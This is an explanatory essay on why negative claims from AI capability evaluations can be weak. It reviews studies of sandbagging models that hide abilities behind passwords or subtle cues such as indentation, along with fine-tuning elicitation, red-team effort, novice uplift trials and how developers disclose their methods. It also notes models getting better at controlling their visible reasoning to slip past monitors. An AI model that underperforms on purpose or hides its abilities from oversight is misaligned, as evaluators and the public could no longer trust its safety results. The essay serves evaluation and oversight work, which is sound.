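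*The Elicitation Game*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, compared prompting, fine-tuning, and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. The researchers tested these methods on ordinary password-locked models and on a tougher kind they made with a technique called circuit-breaking. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains that its own circuit-broken model differs from a simple lock because the training changes the model's internal representations, as well as its answers, when the password is missing.

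On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model, while steering failed. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. Testers who had checked their prompts on the multiple-choice questions and then relied on them for the coding task would have wrongly concluded that these models could not write the code. Combining methods seemed to help. *The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning where possible to make capability evaluations more trustworthy.

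In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which hid an ability, and another team had to identify those two. Both of these models were versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that imitated a much smaller Llama model unless a cue was present. For one of them, called Oak, the cue was the indentation of the text describing its tools. Oak showed its full hacking ability when the text was indented by two spaces, but not when it was indented by the usual four.

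In the first phase the testers had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They relied mainly on prompting, using worked examples and 16 other system prompts, including Bible verses, which they did not expect to help an honest model. Cedar, the other model with a hidden ability, gained less from the prompts than an honest small model did, which led the testers to conclude wrongly that Cedar was the only one of the five fit to deploy.

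Reading the models' transcripts did not work much better. Oak and the honest small model both often failed at hacking because they made faulty tool calls, so the testers could not tell whether a model was hiding an ability or was just bad at using the tools.

In the second phase, they were allowed to train the models. For each task, they fine-tuned a model on one correct demonstration from a stronger model, and this restored Cedar's full performance. They ran out of time to do this for Oak's hacking tasks, but a check after the game showed that it would have worked there too.

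Prompting did worse here than on the multiple-choice questions in *The Elicitation Game*, probably because Cedar had learned to reproduce the ordinary mistakes of a real weaker model. In a trial game with simpler models, prompting had at least raised some suspicion.

The results depended heavily on the choice of training data. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and training it on one usually improved its performance on the others. Oak underperformed only at hacking, and training it on other tasks barely changed its hacking score.

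Training the models to stop refusing also failed to recover Cedar's or Oak's hidden ability. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tests got worse. A helpful-only model may therefore answer everything while some of its abilities stay hidden. Earlier studies had some success with this kind of training. Taylor and colleagues suggest this may be because those studies used training data that was closer to the tests.

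Real sandbagging could be harder to remove. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might do well during training and badly elsewhere. If testers trained it by rewarding good attempts, it might fail so consistently that they had nothing to reward. Supervised fine-tuning also needs correct demonstrations, which may not exist for open-ended research.

Researchers were still looking for alternatives to fine-tuning in 2026. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that acts on a model's internal activity, and treats circuit-broken models as the limit of the method's robustness. For password-locked models, the method uses activity recorded with the password present, which a real tester would not have. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* avoids the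 need for such recordings by using a partly recovered version of the model in place of the unlocked one.

These methods are most useful to people who can already inspect the model's internals. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that its interventions require access to the weights, and that supervised fine-tuning already brings out hidden abilities when testers have that access. Outside testers who have neither the weights nor a fine-tuning service still depend on the developer to do this work.

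### What "we fine-tuned it" leaves out

When a model fails a task after only being prompted, the cause may be a refusal, a format problem or a hidden ability. If it still fails after enough fine-tuning relevant to the task, all of these explanations become less likely, so the result better supports the claim that the model lacks the capability.

The testers fine-tuned Oak during the game on reasoning questions and code completion, and its hacking did not improve. They could have truthfully reported that Oak failed even after fine-tuning, although a single demonstration of a hacking task would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points.

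Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, criticizes AI companies in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* for not testing important versions of their models that are specially trained to show how far someone could push one dangerous ability, such as designing a novel bioweapon. According to Adler, only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and its public reports did not make clear that it was doing so.

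A report that mentions custom fine-tuning without giving details does not answer this criticism. The phrase could mean weeks of training on thousands of relevant problems or an afternoon on unrelated ones. Readers need to know roughly what the data covered, how the testers trained the model and how much training they did.

A commenter on Adler's post, who was on a team that helped start dangerous-capability testing in 2022, recalled warning at the time that the tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of them. That is too harsh a judgment of tests that find a dangerous capability, but it is a fair warning about tests that find none, if those results lead people to relax.

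### What OpenAI disclosed about gpt-oss

In its study of gpt-oss, OpenAI did what Adler had asked for and described much of the effort. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even after "robust fine-tuning", the larger model did not reach the company's High level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

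Readers would learn very little from the word "robust" without the accompanying paper. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, and who could collect specialised data but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts. The biology data included public question sets, internal data and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for the model to find. For cybersecurity, they used 264 hacking challenges.

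The fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had placed below High, by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It also remained worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. The released model had refused often on only one test, where it scored zero, so its scores on the other three were already fairly informative.

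In cybersecurity, the released model never refused, and fine-tuning made no clear difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. No version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised training, repeated attempts, and choosing the best of several possible next steps. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

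The researchers admit that they may have failed to elicit some of the model's ability. Their training data was fairly small and had no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, and their scaffolds were simple. In many of the cybersecurity failures, the model mishandled time limits or abandoned a promising approach too early, which a better scaffold might have prevented. The negative result is therefore stronger evidence about fine-tuning than about what an attacker could build around the model.

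Before the release, OpenAI asked outsiders to review the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI counted nine as adopted. One of the six urgent recommendations was to separate failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability. OpenAI responded by publishing results for a version trained only to stop refusing, which let readers see how much the rest of the training added.

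METR was not fully satisfied. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for High biological and chemical capability in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them with METR. Readers can therefore see much of how OpenAI tested the model, but not how far the model's scores were from the level that would have changed the decision. The review was also narrow, because OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication.

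Wallace and colleagues did not release the fine-tuned weights and described the training only in general terms. They judged that the benefit of publishing this much outweighed the risk of helping an attacker. Other developers could describe their data, method and budget in similar detail without publishing the training examples.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning can damage a model, so a later failure may reflect only the limits of the damaged version. The training against refusals in the auditing game lowered most scores. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a reasoning model may lose its own reasoning style if testers train it on another model's demonstrations. Such damage is avoidable, since Wallace and colleagues brought refusals close to zero while maintaining performance on a difficult science test. Testers can check for damage by comparing the original and fine-tuned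 models on harmless tasks, and can safely publish both scores.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model an ability it did not have. In the auditing game, fine-tuning on one demonstration brought most models close to 100% at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. Fine-tuning raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, compared with 13 points from its password, so it did more than restore the ability that the password unlocked.

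If the question is what an attacker could achieve, it may not matter whether training revealed the ability or taught it, because an attacker who can do the same training gets the same model. The distinction matters more if the training required data or expertise that the attacker lacks. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice probably could not have put together some of their biology data.

The amount of fine-tuning needed gives some indication of whether it uncovered an existing capability or taught a new one. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over about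 10,000 training steps. The filtered models withstood this fine-tuning, which took roughly 17 hours per run on two high-end GPUs.

Models that had learned the material and then received circuit-breaking as a safeguard also scored low at first, but in their case further training on unrelated, harmless text soon undid the safeguard's effect. A reader who saw only the scores from before fine-tuning could not have distinguished the models that lacked the knowledge from those in which it was only suppressed.

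A single demonstration unlocked Cedar, whereas 305 million tokens did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked. This comparison is only suggestive because the models and tasks were different. In the auditing game, a single demonstration also raised an honest model's score on hard science questions by ten points. Still, a model whose score jumps after very little training probably had most of the ability already, and a score that stays low after a large, relevant training run is good evidence that the ability was missing.

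A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't always mean that a model knows more, either. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false biology to try to make them more ignorant, but scores on the threat-related questions often rose. They suspect that the false documents made the models better at exploiting patterns in the tests. On the original version of one four-option test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%.

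O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge limits to their negative result. They tested small models with 6.9 billion parameters, mostly on factual questions, and expect that other methods could extract more. They also note that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands more, although good training data may be hard to get.

The filtered models could also use dangerous information that they had never learned. They did well on questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, which a search tool could supply. Adding circuit-breaking largely prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

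## Whose effort a negative claim has to match

Testers can always try harder than they did, so they can never establish the unqualified claim that "the model cannot do X". But they can check a claim about what particular people with particular resources could do with the model.

The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol cannot build a working exploit for a hardened browser could be tested if it specified a threat actor (the people whose misuse the claim is about), a budget, a form of access and a period. With invented figures, a testable version might be that until the end of June 2027, five professional security researchers with three months and $200,000 of computing, using Sol through OpenAI's public service, could not get it to build such an exploit.

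The claim is still universal, because it covers every method those five researchers might think of. But the testers no longer have to imagine all those methods themselves. They can hire similar people, give them at least as much time and money, and see whether they succeed.

Threat actors differ a great deal. AISI distinguishes them by their technical ability to apply elicitation methods, the computing power they can afford, and their knowledge of the subject, which they need to write good prompts and judge the answers. The form of access also matters, because it determines whether the model's refusals count.

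A finding that a strong threat actor would fail also applies to weaker ones. If the five researchers would fail, an amateur with the same access and less money would almost certainly fail too. Their failure would be much weaker evidence about an intelligence agency with a hundred researchers. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss was useful partly because it described its assumed attacker, so readers could see which attackers the result applied to.

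### When a red team can stand in for attackers

Developers generally can't test a model with real attackers, so they use a red team, a group of people who play the attackers' part. Josh Clymer explains in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* that if the red team is at least as capable as the people it stands in for, its best result is an upper limit on what they could get out of the model. In his example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for terrorists who act alone. The team probably has more members than there are such terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled. Judging the test then means comparing the labour and skills of the two groups.

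An outsider needs some basic facts about the red team to make that comparison. Suppose a developer reports that "a team of experts" failed after two weeks, and the threat actor is a group of three people who could work full-time for six months, or about 3,100 hours. The developer's statement would be true whether the red team had four members, who would have worked 320 hours, about a tenth of the attackers' time, or 40 members, who would have matched it.

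The word "experts" is just as vague. A virologist who has never built a scaffold may get little out of a model, and a software engineer who builds excellent scaffolds may not notice that a laboratory protocol would fail. The outsider also needs to know whether the red team could fine-tune the model or had a version without refusals, because a team limited to the public service can't show what someone with the weights could do. Publishing these facts is as safe as publishing a token budget.

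Google DeepMind sets a slightly different standard in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). It says testers should look for the score a model could reach with improvement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out", whether through fine-tuning, prompting or more computing. DeepMind considers putting in more effort than a threat actor would, adjusted for quality, but thinks this is probably too cautious and a poor use of safety staff's time. It also says the right amount of effort is an open question, because there will always be a way to improve a model's score.

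The difference between matching an attacker and exceeding one matters when there are many attackers. Suppose 20 groups might try to misuse a model, each with a 10% chance of getting what it needs. A red team that exactly matches one of these groups will fail 90% of the time. But if the groups' chances are independent, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) that at least one group succeeds. Clymer's comparison avoids this problem because it sets the contractors against all the lone terrorists together. A developer that matches only a single attacker should say so and estimate how many such attackers there are.

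The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which providers of general-purpose AI models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, also asks for a match. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and matches the capabilities of potential misuse actors. The requirement is sensible, but an outsider can't tell whether a company has met it without knowing which misuse actors the company had in mind and what its testers did.

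### What an attacker can do with $36

Tests can underestimate what an attacker could do on even a small budget, because most of them keep the agent fixed, while an attacker can keep improving it. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much these improvements could add to a model's hacking ability if the attacker had no help from outside experts or stronger models.

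They studied five ways of improving an agent. The attacker can make more attempts or let each attempt run for more rounds. The attacker can also have the model improve the agent by rewriting its instructions after a failure, training on its own successful attempts, or redesigning the workflow in its scaffold.

Wei and colleagues ran an agent built on a freely downloadable model with 32 billion parameters on 36 test tasks from a hacking competition for high-school students. In a single attempt of up to 20 rounds, the agent solved 58% of the tasks on average. With eight hours of computing on one high-end GPU, which cost less than $36, the success rate rose by more than 40% relative to that baseline, to above 81%.

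Having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure worked best, better than simply repeating the attempt. Training it on just 33 of its own successful attempts also improved its performance on new tasks. Longer training made its attempts more alike, so additional attempts helped less.

Part of the gain came from allowing the agent several attempts instead of one. This is fair if the attacker can start again after a failure, such as when studying a copy of a program on their own computer. But if a login page locks the account after a few wrong passwords, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which takes more computing. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the two situations separately, and a negative claim about hacking should state which one it covers.

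The model was weak by current standards and the tasks were easy, so there is no reason to expect the same 40% from a frontier model on a hard target. But the finding that the improvement took little money and expertise does carry over. Wei and colleagues compared their method with seven earlier benchmarks and reports, including model reports from OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the seven had let the model refine its instructions, train on its own successes or redesign its workflow. A model's failure in one of those tests is therefore evidence only about attackers who never change the agent, and few attackers with $36 to spend would leave it unchanged.

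### A laboratory trial in which novices did the elicitation

Many of the people a developer worries about might lack the skill at using a model that a red team is supposed to have. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work, and let the novices do their own prompting.

The trial had 153 participants, none with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone, using harmless materials, on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their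 safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were off. All participants had four hours of training in using such models.

On the main measure, completing all three core tasks, four of the 77 participants with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data were therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

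The nine successes mean that this is not a finding that novices can't do the work. The negative finding is that AI did not detectably increase the number who could. (Even the nine had not built a virus from start to finish, because the tasks were separate and partly simplified, and the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials.)

The trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance (a sensitivity of 0.36) of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Suppose a reader had thought there was a 30% chance that AI doubled the odds and a 70% chance that it made no difference. Learning that the result was not statistically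 significant should lower the 30% only to about 22%.

Other measures gave weak signs that AI helped. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit therefore looks unlikely for these people and these models, but a moderate one is quite possible.

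It is harder to judge how well the participants used the models. Their individual token use over the eight weeks ranged from almost none to 1.4 million, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. But those who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, so more prompting of the same kind would probably not have helped.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhang from the one behind Cybench) gives stronger evidence that novices leave some of a model's ability unused. Participants worked on biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, yet the models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them. The study involved no laboratory work, so it can't show how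 much the trial's participants would have gained from better prompting.

Whether poor prompting is a flaw in the trial depends on the claim. METR (2026) points out, in a post by one of the trial's senior authors, that such trials measure a combination of what the model can do and how well the participants use it. Clumsy prompting belongs in the test if the claim is about novices working alone with a chatbot, because real novices would be clumsy too, but it is under-elicitation if the claim is about what the model could contribute to anyone's project. The trial provides almost no evidence about experts, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, and METR expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder to run. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with additional software built around the models.

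A later analysis changed the explanation for the failures. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and then join them in the laboratory. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that the rest lacked practical skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks. Many had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate for the practical step was as high as 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 had made the right choice.

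Much of the difficulty was therefore in a step that a good model could do on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 made important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled poor prompts much worse. A novice with a 2026 model would get better advice and need less skill to get it. The trial's negative finding is still evidence about the models it tested, but it is weak evidence about their successors, so anyone who quotes it should include the date.

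### Why negative claims expire

The trial's result became less relevant because newer models replaced the ones it had tested. A negative claim about a single model can also become outdated, even if the model's weights stay the same, because people publish better scaffolds and training methods and computing gets cheaper. A budget of $200,000 may therefore buy an attack next year that it could not buy today.

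The choice of scaffold alone can greatly change how capable a model appears. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison in which one model's pass rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on which publicly ranked scaffold ran it. A developer who had tested the model only with the worst of these scaffolds could have honestly claimed that it lacked a capability it would have shown with a better one.

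Clymer accepts that no red team can stand in for everyone who will ever work on machine learning. The comparison with attackers works only while the model and the available methods stay fixed. The suggested remedy is to forecast improvements and repeat the tests as methods advance. When outsiders publish a better scaffold, the red team can use it too, so a team that was ahead of lone terrorists should stay ahead. The EU code likewise calls on companies to keep assessing risks after a model is on the market. METR (2025) has drafted an example company framework with set trigger points for repeating brief or full evaluations.

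Repeat tests take time, however. METR notes that four new frontier models came out during the novice trial, and suggests large trials about twice a year, with quicker benchmark tests in between. If a trial finds more danger than expected, the developer can tighten its safeguards. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely in the meantime.

That reasoning assumes that the developer still controls the model. When a developer releases the weights, other people keep their own copies, and the developer can't add safeguards to those or withdraw them. If later tests show that its old claim is now false, it can do little about it. A negative claim used to justify releasing weights therefore has to hold for as long as people might use the model, even against methods invented after the test.

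### How large a safety margin has to be

Developers can allow for some of this by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. Google DeepMind's paper describes setting a safety buffer, which is needed because nobody can run evaluations constantly. The developer chooses a test result that indicates a model is still some distance from the dangerous threshold, and starts preparing safeguards when a model gets that result. Some developers express the distance in months, and others in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in training methods. Under the EU code, companies similarly judge risks against defined tiers with built-in safety margins, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

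For example, suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can solve 60% of a set of tasks, and repeats its tests every six months. If better elicitation tends to add 15 percentage points in six months, the developer should have stronger safeguards ready for any model that scores 45% or more today. If the developer releases the weights, it would need a margin that covers several years, and might find that only a very weak model scores low enough.

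The margin also has to cover whatever the testers missed. Clymer notes that imperfect elicitation is acceptable if the safety margin is large enough to allow for it, but it is hard to know how large that is. According to research AISI cites, elicitation techniques can improve performance as much as a fivefold or greater increase in training compute, so a single technique could use up a fourfold buffer. When Project Zero reran Meta's buffer overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score moved across nearly the whole scale, so no reasonable margin would have made the original test safe to rely on.

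A margin is therefore only as reliable as the elicitation used to measure it. A score 15 points below the threshold is fairly reassuring if skilled testers had spent months on the scaffold and had stopped finding improvements. The same score from a plain prompt, with one attempt per task, could be well below what an ordinary attacker would achieve in the first week.

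## What published reports disclose about elicitation

Outsiders need to know how a developer tested its model to judge whether the developer's safety margin is wide enough, and they usually have only the model report to go by. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard mentioned earlier, lists what they need from that report. It has 28 criteria for reports on question sets about chemistry and biology, and three concern elicitation. A report gets half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum level and a full point for also meeting all or most of the criterion's other requirements.

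### The three elicitation criteria

At minimum, a report must state which model versions the developer tested, whether any of them was the released version, and whether each had its full safeguards. To earn full credit, a developer that tested only an earlier or altered version must also estimate how that version's abilities compare with the released model's. An altered version can be weaker than the released one. OpenAI's o1 scored better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, which suggests that training a model not to refuse can also reduce its abilities.

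For safeguards, the developer must at least say which ones were active in each test and whether the testers tried to bypass them. For full credit, the developer must also give some measure of the testers' effort, such as hours of work, or a reason for not trying. If refusals affected the results, the developer should say by how much, for example by counting the questions the model refused. The count would show readers when a score of zero came from refusals, as it did for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

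The criterion on methods has the longest list of requirements. To meet the minimum, the developer must briefly describe how it prompted the model, how it chose among several answers, and which tools, scaffold and fine-tuning it used. If the scaffold is public, its name is enough. For full credit, the developer must also describe the fine-tuning data, explain how it designed the prompts (with examples if possible), and state the token and time limits.

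For claims that a model lacks a capability, the minimum level should require developers to disclose the token cap. A developer can currently earn half a point without revealing whether each attempt had 2 million tokens or 50 million. In the earlier example, that difference determined how strongly ten failures supported such a claim.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer that disclosed using one careless prompt, no tools and a tiny token budget could earn full marks for a useless test, although readers would then know to ignore the result. Developers can also omit hazardous details without losing credit if an independent body has seen those details and vouches for the work.

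Two of the other criteria help readers interpret a model's failure on a test. The first is whether the report states what score would show that the model lacks the capability, and whether the developer chose that score before running the test. The second is whether the report gives results under different conditions. In an invented example, a model averages 47.3% with the standard set-up and 52.6% with additional scaffolding. It reaches 63.7% when it also gets more resources and the testers count the best of five runs. Readers could see from these results that the score was still rising as the testers put in more effort, even if the developer published none of its prompts.

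### Three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard, which they had helped to write. These reports were among the most detailed of their time. All three came out before the standard, so the developers had not been trying to meet it. For most of the tests, two of the researchers graded the reporting independently, then settled disagreements with the third. They also sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

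Of the 23 applicable criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one of the three reports. No report met any of the other seven, which included the criterion on elicitation methods. All three scored zero on that criterion for every test because none gave even the complete minimum list. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that many reports contain some basic information about elicitation, but it was not enough for readers to judge whether a more tailored method would have changed the result.

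The reports did better on other criteria. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, at least in part, for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. None of the three companies stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion about its model.

Even the answer format of a test can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation that created the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires the model to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have had a ceiling near 59%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's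 report, so readers had little reason to suspect that the tie was misleading.

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published studies, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (For the virology test, the experts had taken the harder format, which made Gemini look better than a fair comparison would.)

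The comparison covers one type of test in three reports from a single season. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time, but they chose developers that were already more transparent than the rest of the field. Some other companies had published no report for their main model or had said too little about these tests to be worth comparing.

### Conclusions without reasons

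Stein-Perlman had argued more broadly in June 2025, in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, that developers seldom explain how they get from their results to the conclusion that a model is safe, and that they publish too little for outsiders to judge the elicitation.

OpenAI's report on o3, for example, does not explain why the model's biology results put it just below OpenAI's High level instead of just above it. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would have put them at that level. On one of the four biology tests, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was reaching saturation. On the other three, it matched or beat the human experts.

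Anthropic thought that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities but that Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet was the weaker model. Stein-Perlman observes that a model can be weaker than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. In its earlier report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that one set of biology questions was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out a capability. It then wrote in the Claude 4 report that its models were below the threshold on that set, without repeating or withdrawing the warning.

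In these cases, better elicitation could only have raised scores that were already high, so poor elicitation is not the main weakness. The claims that a model lacks the capability depend on an unstated argument that a model can do very well on the tests and still lack it.

A commenter on the post defended Anthropic's demanding thresholds by arguing that tests of this kind don't require long-term memory or learning on the job, and that much of the difference between test scores and real usefulness comes from those abilities. The laboratory trial with novices gives this argument a little support, since AI did not detectably increase the number of people who completed the core tasks. But a developer that relies on this argument should make it in the report, so that readers can ask whether it still holds for the next model.

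Stein-Perlman concludes that models' reported capabilities are substantially, and "sometimes massively," weaker than their real ones. The evidence includes the RE-Bench scores and Meta's exploitation tests described earlier. Stein-Perlman admits picking the worst examples, because public information does not allow a systematic check. The examples therefore show only that some companies' tests were poor and that outsiders could not tell how many others were. Another commenter claimed to know that Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown software flaws, and that the cyber results were therefore too low, but gave no details that anyone could check.

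Reporting has since changed in ways that partly answer the complaint, whether or not the complaint prompted them. OpenAI described its fine-tuning of gpt-oss at length later in 2025. Anthropic began to publish risk reports, which give an argument for each conclusion as well as test scores. For the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the text it had redacted from the public version and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. For its review of the February 2026 report, METR also received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence.

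In April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the authority to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for the company to choose only friendly reviewers, but it doesn't guarantee that the public will learn more about elicitation.

### Negative claims in reports from 2026

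Two model reports from 2026, both described earlier, show how much disclosures about elicitation still vary in detail. The table breaks down what OpenAI disclosed about its search for exploits with GPT-5.6 Sol and what Anthropic disclosed about the RNA design test it gave Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Test | Given | Summarised | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit search with GPT-5.6 Sol | Names of two targets, Chromium and Firefox | Scaffold, as software that pursues many lines of investigation in parallel; effort, as several days of "high test-time-compute" | Prompts, code of the scaffold, amount of computing |
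| RNA design with Claude Mythos 5.1 | Tools, two-hour limit, one million tokens, eight attempts, scores of 57 people | Prompt, as "minimal" | Text of the prompt, scaffold, the RNA sequences |

OpenAI's description shows that the search was more than a quick try. But "high" could mean spending $100 or $100,000 on computing per target, and the right estimate of the test's sensitivity depends on which. Outsiders have disputed Anthropic's figures, which they could do because the figures are precise.

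Anthropic's well-documented RNA-design test does little to support its claim that Mythos 5.1 is below the CB-2 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The model did well, which counts slightly against that claim. According to MCNAIR, whose reviewers questioned the token budget, the claim rests mostly on red-teaming, in which the model failed to supply good strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. These exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

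The number of experts matters in the same way as the number of attempts. Suppose the model has the ability, and each expert has a 30% chance of asking in a way that brings it out. If their chances are independent, three experts would all miss it 34% of the time (0.7^3), and nine would only 4% of the time (0.7^9). Experts with the same training are likely to ask similar questions, so adding more of them would help less than these figures suggest.

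Anthropic published a risk report on August 14, 2026, covering the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

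To reach its estimate, Anthropic divides the risk into several types of misalignment, treats each as a product of probabilities, and argues that most of those probabilities are low. An important premise is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the mechanisms that oversee them. This is a negative claim about a model acting on its own. Barnett and Thiergart thought a failed test was least informative in this case, because the model might underperform on purpose.

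Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, long-term strategic deception or evasion of oversight. It also reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks. If the monitoring relies on that reasoning, it becomes less sensitive as models get better at controlling it, so finding none of these behaviors would be weaker evidence of their absence in Mythos 5.1 than in an older model. To judge how much weaker, a reader would need to know what the monitors examined and how often they caught models that testers had instructed to hide something.

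In an April 2026 report, Anthropic explained that it redacts text from its risk reports that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The 2025 pilot had nearly the same rule, but METR received all the redacted text. In April, Anthropic said only that it would give the redacted text to "some external reviewers", as well as to an internal team and its technical employees. It asks these reviewers to comment on the redactions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force when the August report appeared, has separate sections on redactions and external review.

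The rule doesn't separate redactions made to prevent misuse from those made for commercial reasons. Readers would want to know which is which, because a passage removed to prevent misuse probably describes something a model can do, while one removed for commercial reasons may not. Stating the reason beside each redaction would normally reveal very little.

### What academic papers leave out

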